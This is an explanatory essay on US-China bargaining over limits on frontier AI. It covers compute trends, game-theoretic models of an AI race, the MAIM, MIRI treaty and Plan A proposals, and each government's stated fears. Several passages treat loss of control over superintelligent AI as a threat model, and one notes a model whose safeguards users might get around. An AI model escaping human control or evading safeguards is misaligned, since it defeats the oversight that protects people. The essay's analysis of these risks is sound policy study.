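# Great-Power Bargaining over Limits on AI Development

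## What would be limited, and who would bargain over it

In great-power bargaining over AI development, rival states use talks, offers and threats to settle which AI activities must stop. The United States and China matter most because their companies do most of the work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, and either government could carry on if the other stopped alone. They would bargain over limits, which are agreed ceilings or bans on AI activities such as training a model above a set amount of compute. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems. Most proposals start with compute because a foreign inspector can count chips, unlike ideas.

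### Training, running and automated research

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Computers set the weights during training by adjusting them repeatedly, using huge amounts of data, until the outputs improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as hundreds of billions to trillions of weights whose workings remain largely opaque to the people who trained them. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. For the most notable models, that number has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By early 2025, the leading AI supercomputers each had more than 100,000 AI chips, cost billions of dollars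 and drew as much power as a medium-sized city.

Running one copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while one copy can run on a cluster of a few. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a group in Berkeley that wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development.) Running models still takes many chips in total, because a company with millions of users runs many copies at once, as would a state that wanted AI to do the work of a large staff.

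Stopping a big training run is much easier than containing the finished model, because the run needs a big site, which is hard to hide. The finished model is a file. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett points out that a state could delete every copy of a dangerous model and still have no way to prove it to a rival. Even so, a ceiling on training compute weakens with time, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. The rate of this improvement is poorly known, and the estimates Barnett collects range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

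Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work that human researchers now do in AI companies: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. If AI systems could do all of it, progress could feed on itself. A capable model finds better training methods, the company uses them to train a more capable model, and that model takes over the research, with as many copies at work as the available chips allow. Very fast progress of this kind is an intelligence explosion. Scher and colleagues think it could lead within months or a few years to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (In September 2026 the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general. The proposals below all use the word in the narrower sense.)

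Models that can automate research could speed up algorithmic progress simply by running, as Barnett notes, so a ceiling on training would not restrict them once they existed. The loop also runs faster with more compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, makes this point in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If a deal held for some years while data centres kept growing, and then collapsed, the race would restart with perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute.

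Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was then the end of 2028. By 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) had reported in the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that newer evidence pointed to earlier dates. Nobody has observed the complete loop, and a government that doubts it can happen will see less value in stopping it.

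### States with no enforcer above them

Realism, a school of thought in international relations, starts from the absence of any authority above states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies it to AI and argues that, without such an authority to protect them, states rely on their own strength for security. They do this more from necessity than from a wish to dominate, since threats can appear without warning and help may not come. So they watch their power relative to that of others, and a rival's rise alarms them even when the rival has done nothing hostile.

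No court can enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing as it would a contract between two companies, so the agreement lasts only while each government prefers keeping it to breaking it. A state may give up a good deal of money for a limit, but it will still abandon the limit if it comes to believe that its survival is at stake. The two governments also can't read each other's intentions. A data centre that serves office workers this year could train an AI that designs weapons the next, and neither government can tell a sincere promise from a false one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 blog essay, concludes that a deal has to leave both sides better off even if each expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

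Realism treats a state as one actor, but private companies own most of the chips and employ most of the researchers, so a president who signs a limit must then impose it on them. Realism also tends to leave out smaller states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in other states by offering access to AI and security benefits, and to use sanctions where those offers fail.

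### How a negotiated limit differs from other restraints

Governments and companies can slow AI without bargaining with a rival. Domestic regulation binds only a state's own firms. Barnett says a state that slows its own development this way risks falling behind, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A company's voluntary pause is even less binding, since the company can end it at any time and its competitors need not follow. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that such pauses can alter a contest in which governments see AI as a route to military advantage.

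An export ban restrains the rival but leaves the state that imposes it free to continue developing AI. Because the rival hasn't agreed to the ban, it has a strong incentive to smuggle chips or learn to make its own. Under a negotiated limit, each side accepts restraint on the condition that the other does too, which is why so much of every serious proposal is about checking compliance.

Measures a country adopts on its own can become part of a negotiation. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules, which would make the domestic rules an opening offer. A country can also offer to lift an export ban in exchange for concessions.

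### The two powers in late 2026

What each side can demand depends on what it expects to get without a deal. The alternative to a deal on AI is usually a race, and the United States is ahead in it, though the size of its lead depends on how it is measured.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index built to put old and new systems on one scale. The best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Other measures give a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of its tests used questions that developers could not have seen in advance, which guards against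 scores inflated by training on the test questions. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Three to eight months is a fair summary for recent public models, but it may not hold for unreleased ones. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, so today's lag may be the wrong measure for bargaining. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces from its own compute, talent and data, and what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and above all distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar view in November, finding that much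 of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee was arguing for penalties on that extraction, so its finding is advocacy. Kokotajlo agrees on the main point, however, and infers that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If so, an American pause would gain more than the six months that Scher and colleagues allow. How much more depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown, which these sources do not establish.

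The gap in compute is much wider. In early 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put the American share of world AI supercomputer performance at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, based on a dataset of more than 500 machines. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI published in November, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to work out how much power the computers could draw, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit of compute. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

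The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Only two other Chinese sites looked likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The gap between the biggest sites also seems unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters, to 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. On that trend, it would more than quadruple over the same period.

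China has enough electricity but is short of chips, which few organisations anywhere can make. Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China are among the handful of companies that design AI chips, and Astral Codex Ten lists the factories that matter as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Barnett adds that the specialised memory and lithography machines these factories depend on also come from a handful of suppliers. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's output, measured in total computing power, is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, and they attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in catching up to US export controls.

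The tightest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. By then, Huawei's slower chips will hold it back more than its memory supply.

China's position in a race therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that favours keeping export controls, calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. The American hold on the supply chain is also vulnerable because so much of the production is in Taiwan, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that tensions there are rising.

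### Three proposals

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is the idea that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, arguing that a state would see a rival's success as a threat to its survival. MAIM needs no treaty, and the three believe it already describes the AI powers' situation.

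Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft agreement, a treaty text, in the same year. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above a FLOP threshold, move AI chips into monitored facilities and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and that the United States would give up its lead under it.

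Plan A, the most detailed of the three, comes from *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In this year-by-year scenario, the two governments agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, open their AI research to each other and the public, and let other companies and countries catch up. The plan also includes mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy the compute the other built after the deal.

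In the scenario, an American president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek the deal. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, whereas without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

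The AI Futures Project recommends this but does not predict that it will happen. It puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, though Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, according to Lawfare's introduction to its interview with him. He told 80,000 Hours that even if governments adopted the plan, he would still see roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

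## Why rivals could both prefer a limit to a race

Plan A would have each government give up something it might win in a race. A government might agree for reasons like those that lead states to settle disputes without fighting. Wars use up lives and money, and both sides usually know this beforehand, so they could in principle agree on roughly the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to reach such agreements. His model carries over to AI with one large change, because both sides can lose an AI race.

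### The room for a deal

In Fearon's simplest example, two players divide $100. If they agree on a split, each keeps their share. If they fight, each pays $20 for an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives both players more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than a fight.

More generally, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the two states cA and cB, measured as fractions of the prize. A prefers peace if its share is above p − cA, and B prefers peace if A's share is below p + cB. The shares in between are the bargaining range, the deals that both sides prefer to their fallback (what each expects to get without a deal). The range is cA + cB wide, so the costs of fighting make room for a settlement. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but its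 strength doesn't close the range.

Optimism can prevent a deal. If fighting costs each player $20 and each is certain of winning the $100, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split gives them both that much.

In the model, costs count relative to the value of the prize, so a given cost matters less as the prize grows. A government that expected the winner of an AI race to control the world's future would give little weight to the price of the data centres. If money were the only cost of racing, there would be very little room for a deal.

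### Why states fight anyway

Fearon gives three reasons why two rational states might fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. One is that states have private information about their own strength and can gain by misrepresenting it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It repeatedly offered compromises, which Russia refused. Japan couldn't correct Russia's mistake, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Similarly, a government that wanted to prove how good its best unreleased AI model was might have to reveal something about how to build it.

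A deal can also fail even when both sides know all the facts. In a commitment problem, a party cannot bind itself to keep a deal once its power or incentives change. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger, but nobody could have held it to that promise. On this account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the First World War by itself, but he thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

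His remaining reason, which he finds less convincing, is that some prizes may be impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, followed a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. But states can usually get around this problem by linking one issue to another, taking turns or paying each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

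In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are also commitment problems. If two states want the same throne and one would win it in a war with probability p, they could instead hold a lottery with the same odds. Each would have the same chance of getting the throne, and neither would suffer the losses of a war. Both should prefer the lottery, but the loser might refuse to honour the result.

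He also worked out when a commitment problem leads to war. Suppose B is strong today and A will soon be stronger. To keep B from attacking, A must offer B as much as B could get by fighting now. A can give up everything it has today and promise more later, but B won't believe a promise that would leave A with less than A could by then take by force. If the most A can credibly offer is too little, B fights. This happens when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what would be left to share after each side received what it could get by fighting.

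If states A and B care enough about the future, and A's chance of winning a war is about to rise by Δ, then B fights when Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, B fights when A's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Economic growth seldom shifts the balance between great powers that far in a short time, but an intelligence explosion might do it in months.

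### An AI race in the same terms

Both articles are about war. The adaptation to AI below is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are invented to show how the parts interact.

Two states race to build superintelligence. With probability r, the race ends in a catastrophe that ruins both. If it doesn't, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Racing costs each state c. Winning is worth 1, while defeat and ruin are both worth 0. A deal gives A a share s of whatever is at stake and gives B the rest. Then:

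- A accepts if s ≥ (1 − r)p − c
- B accepts if 1 − s ≥ (1 − r)(1 − p) − c

When both states make the same estimates, the bargaining range is r + 2c wide, where r is the risk of catastrophe and c is each state's spending on the race as a share of the prize's value. A higher risk widens the range, and unlike the spending share, the risk does not shrink as the prize grows.

The table uses c = 0.05 throughout. In the first row, A expects 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.51 from racing, so it will not accept less.

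| What the states believe | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Values of s that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: r = 0.2, and A wins with p = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.51 to 0.81 |
| A: r = 0.05, own chance 0.8. B: r = 0.02, own chance 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.54 | None |
| Both: r = 0.5. Own chances 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 to 0.75 |
| A: r = 0.05, own chance 0.8. B: r = 0.5, own chance 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.71 to 0.75 |

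In the second row, both states are overconfident and neither sees much danger. Together they demand 1.25 times what there is to share. In the third row, they are just as overconfident about winning, but both think the race has an even chance of ruining them, so a wide range of deals is possible. The two states therefore don't have to agree about who would win to reach a deal. With these chances of winning, a deal becomes possible once both put r at about 0.21 or higher.

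*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if frontier AI develops at full speed and about 40% under rules that cap each company's risk. It also uses a lower case of 25%, which would still be enough for both rivals to prefer a limit to a race. These figures are scenario inputs, though, and a government could reasonably reject all of them.

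In the fourth row, only B is afraid. Deals still exist, but B gets at most 0.29, compared with as much as 0.65 in the third row, where A is afraid too. A state that fears catastrophe therefore has a reason to hide its fear, just as a weak state has a reason to hide its weakness. As a result, two frightened governments could both appear confident.

Some of the disagreement about r may be sincere. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, and that when real leaders don't, the question may be too complex for them. This seems to describe AI risk fairly well, since much of the evidence is public and experts still disagree. Better evidence might narrow that kind of disagreement, but hard bargaining probably wouldn't. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis lowered their estimate of their own chances of winning because the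 other side refused to back down.

The table also assumes that a deal is perfectly safe. If every deal in the first row carried the 15% risk that Kokotajlo sees even under Plan A, the range would shrink to between 0.60 and 0.78. For both rivals to prefer a limit, it has to be considerably safer than the race it replaces, and a badly designed one might not be.

A larger assumption is that both states keep the deal. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever trusts wrongly is dead and can't retaliate. The equivalent in AI is a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond an agreed limit. In the first row, if a secret head start adds 0.1 to a state's chance of winning, A keeps the deal only if s is at least 0.59, and B only if s is at most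 0.73. If the head start adds 0.2, A needs at least 0.67, but B will accept at most 0.65. No share then gives both states a reason to comply, even though both would still prefer a deal that lasted over an open race.

If racing is dangerous enough, neither state is tempted to cheat. If r is 0.5, a breakout is worth at most 0.45 even to a state certain to win by it, so an even split would hold. But this assumes that a breakout is as dangerous as an open race. A state racing alone could take more care, which would make cheating attractive again.

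### The case that racing defeats itself

Much therefore depends on how dangerous a race is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the people who most want to race should think it very dangerous. They accept the premises behind calls for an American superintelligence programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but try to show that they count against racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.

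Both arguments assume that the winner gains a decisive advantage. For Katzke and Futerman, this means a military lead large enough to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Such a lead would require a very fast leap in capability, because rivals would either keep up with a gradual rise or intervene.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this premise for much of their paper but also give the best reasons to doubt it. Dominance may require being many steps ahead rather than one. Rivals can steal the leading model's weights, distil its outputs or sabotage its data centre. Military strength may also still depend on how many weapons a state can manufacture. However, a lead of a few months can mean a large lead in capability. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes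 only about three months. A rival following the same path six months behind would be less than halfway through when the leader finished.

If the premise is false, there is no trap. A government might want AI for ordinary economic or military advantage, but Katzke and Futerman treat that as a different kind of competition, and their argument doesn't apply to it.

They also assume that states are rational, well informed about superintelligence and concerned above all with survival. A rival that didn't believe in superintelligence would have no reason to race towards it, as they point out, but it would have little reason to sign a limit either. States also don't always act as one. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose war over a settlement that would be better for the country, if fighting and winning makes the faction more likely to stay in power.

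Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these premises, the first of which is war. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. They argue that a state can avoid this risk only if its rivals are unaware of what superintelligence means, do not know about the project, or expect to win the race themselves. But if rivals were unaware of what superintelligence means, there would be no reason to race them. A project of this size would also be very hard to hide, and rivals who expected to win would be close behind, which would leave no time for safety.

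The main objection is that attacking a nuclear power is close to suicidal. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so this part of their argument requires the attacker to believe it can keep the war limited. The early Cold War gives some reason to doubt that a state would attack. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower appears to have weighed a preventive war against the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force, but the United States never launched one.

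The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate its probability, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could give one side a decisive advantage should consider loss of control more likely. A system able to overwhelm every army would be the worst one to lose control of, and pulling so far ahead that quickly would leave very little time to learn how to control it.

A supporter of racing can reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't stop without falling behind. They add that controlling the model would not prevent a preventive war or stop its owners from misusing it. This seems right about a close race, but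 less so about a state with a long lead, which could use some of that lead to work on safety.

Finally, Katzke and Futerman argue that winning the race could end the American democracy that the United States wanted to protect, because the few people in control of an American superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over the rest of the country as over China. But some of those people might also be deciding whether to race, and they could see such power as a benefit. The argument also applies less to a one-party state.

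### Temptation or mistrust

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma because of its dangers. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

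Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma and change the payoffs as their argument proceeds. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who want to race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
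| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Counting the risks makes a race worse for both states, but racing remains the better choice whatever the rival does. This changes only in the third row, where racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint, so a state has nothing to gain by racing while its rival holds back. Restraint is clearly better only in the fourth row. The conclusion therefore depends less on the list of risks than on doubts about the decisive advantage and on the benefits of cooperation. A critic can fairly object that the fourth row includes those benefits before it has been shown that rivals can cooperate.

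The size of the payoffs does matter to a state that is unsure what its rival will do. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is more than one in nine. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the chance must be more than one in three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even far from perfect verification could be enough.

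In one counterexample, a country still prefers to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. Suppose it also considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. A government that cares most about national survival would then go ahead, despite the threat to humanity. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

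The race may not be a trust dilemma at all. Fearon thought that two states should be able to escape a trust dilemma by talking, since neither wants to cheat. If he is right, a long race between two governments that are in contact would suggest that they see the payoffs differently or that cheating tempts them. In Gan's model, both countries gain from restraint, but each is tempted to advance secretly, so the agreement needs monitoring. A race is also a stable outcome in the model, because neither country would want to stop alone.

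Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because governments influence each other and a state that races may convince its rival to do the same. They also argued in 2025 that no real AGI race had begun, since governments were investing relatively little and talent still moved between countries. But companies can race without much government money, and a foreign government might not be able to distinguish a race between companies from a national programme.

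### Can states divide control of superintelligence?

The illustration assumed that s could take any value, as if the two states were sharing money. A decisive advantage looks much harder to share, since a state either has one or doesn't. The usual remedies for indivisible prizes fail here for the reason Powell gives. If the United States built superintelligence after promising China 30% of the proceeds, nothing could make it pay. If the two drew lots to decide who would build it, the loser would have a strong reason to back out before the winner finished. If they took turns controlling it, the first holder would never have to give it up. They might build a system that acts only when both governments approve, but each would have to trust that the other had no private copy of the weights.

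Under a limit, no state has superintelligence, and states divide things that are easier to share: chips, the use of existing AI, and the positions from which they would restart if the limit ended. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this removes its rival's reason to attack. In classical balance-of-power politics, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. Plan A's shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate, has a similar purpose.

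Whether states could trade compute gradually depends on how it affects their power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength. If each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, the states never fight, and one gradually cedes territory to the other. If a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, as the loss of a mountain pass might, bargaining can break down into war. Powell finds that the jump must be fairly large to guarantee a breakdown. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must change the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. If AI capability rises steadily with compute, the two powers could trade chips a few at a time. But there may be a level of compute at which automated research starts to speed up its own progress. Near that level, which neither government knows,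 a few more chips could cause a sudden jump in power.

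## What the United States and China each want and fear

Whether the two governments could agree on a limit depends on how dangerous each thinks AI is and how well each expects to do in a race. Outsiders have to infer both, because a government that fears AI has a reason to hide its fear, and leaders adjust what they say to please voters, companies and other countries. Actions are often better evidence than statements, though they can have several explanations.

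A government might want limits on AI development because it fears losing control of AI, domination by its rival, misuse of AI by third parties, or upheaval at home.

### Losing control of AI

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in DigiChina's *Forum* that she knew of no earlier time when Xi had mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. But the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, technical guidance from September 2025, already treated it as a risk to prevent.

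Xi may not mean what AI safety researchers mean. Arcesati points out that Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable", a word that can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But Xi distinguished the "inherent" risks of AI from its "secondary" ones, which could mean he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real change in how Chinese officials approach the safety of AI models. They treated it as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to talk about it as those models approached the frontier. Lu leaves open whether the officials are worried or want to look like responsible world leaders. China still regulates the uses of AI much more closely than the models themselves.

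President Trump has been less consistent. In January 2025 he spoke of AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away", and Brundage and Werner took this as a sign that he understood the risk (*America First Meets Safety First*, 2025). But in September 2026 he told reporters "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

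Later that month, after a run of alarming safety failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside testing and oversight by an independent board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but leaves the companies to police themselves.

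The government also has a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Outsiders know little about how it works. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups complained that the process was confidential and asked Trump to publish it.

Both governments accept in public that AI needs controls, but neither Xi's speech nor the accord, as Basu describes it, limits how capable a model may become. Such weak measures would make sense for a government that sees little danger, or for one that is frightened but doesn't believe its rival would ever stop.

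### The rival's dominance

American leaders say openly that they want to beat China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters in the AI race, even though he and Xi had just agreed to a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. A week later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

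US policy mostly fits these statements. The government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay opposing the restrictions, attributes them partly to a belief that the country whose company reaches AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. American politicians also worry about ordinary economic competition and accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. Beijing calls that accusation "groundless" (Ng and Chan, 2026).

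Washington is also unwilling to accept an international authority over AI. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) described the American position as "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty". This position counts against a treaty run by an international body, but less against a bilateral deal that each government enforces at home.

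Xi criticized American dominance without naming the United States. In Shanghai he opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others, which was obviously aimed at export controls. He also said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

Xi's alternative is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, which China and its partners founded in Shanghai in July. DW lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) presents WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South. At the ceremony, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China sees WAICO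 as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to get developing countries to adopt Chinese AI. Nothing in Xi's speech suggests that WAICO would restrict what its members build.

Chinese leaders can resent American dominance without fearing for the survival of the state. Brundage and Werner thought in April 2025 that these leaders didn't yet see AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, but warned that this could change if the United States used AI mainly to seek military supremacy or to stir up dissent inside China. Similarly, according to the Cairo Review essay, officials in Beijing knew about the American talk of a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through what it implied. Both judgements come from outsiders and are more than a year old.

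### Misuse by third parties

The fear that terrorists will use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid is the easiest for the two governments to share, because neither would gain from such an attack. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recounts that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". In September, Xi told Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account of the talks reported in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026).

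The American government has acted on this fear even though this did some harm to its own industry. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration, which had opposed all AI regulation, ordered a halt to the deployment of Anthropic's model Claude because people might get around its safeguards. He was struck by how quickly the administration had changed its mind.

China has a harder choice, because its companies publish the weights of many of their best models, and anyone can download them, including terrorists. Xi nevertheless encouraged open source again in July. Schaefer thinks the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Media reports suggest that Beijing may restrict access to some of them, but Arcesati can't tell whether it would do so for safety or to keep valuable know-how at home.

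Agreeing about misuse brings the two governments only a little closer to limiting their own AI, because they could keep strong models away from everyone else while each trained stronger ones for itself.

### Upheaval at home

China began regulating AI largely because of its possible effects at home. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, writes that the early rules covered how AI created and spread information online, to keep it from disrupting the state's existing controls. Regulators have since required labels on AI-generated content and set strict rules for companion chatbots, and are working on safeguards for AI agents. They also require companies to register and test models. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says this did not dramatically slow innovation.

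The US government seems more worried about regulation than about upheaval. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. But the dialogue the two governments planned over the summer was to cover models that could "upend labor markets", according to Asia Times (2026).

Fear of unemployment or unrest could lead a government to support a limit, since slower progress gives workers and governments more time to adjust. But it can also address these problems by regulating how people use AI, as China does with chatbots, while its companies keep training stronger models.

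### Why the leader and the follower value a limit differently

The leading state gives up more by accepting a limit, because it expects to win the race. The follower expects to lose, and a limit would give it some protection from the leader. The follower should therefore want a limit more, provided it knows it is behind and thinks being behind is dangerous.

Kokotajlo doubts China's leaders see things this way yet. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and probably believe time is on their side, because they expect China to prevail eventually in AI, military power and economic strength. As long as they hold both views, they have little reason to make a deal.

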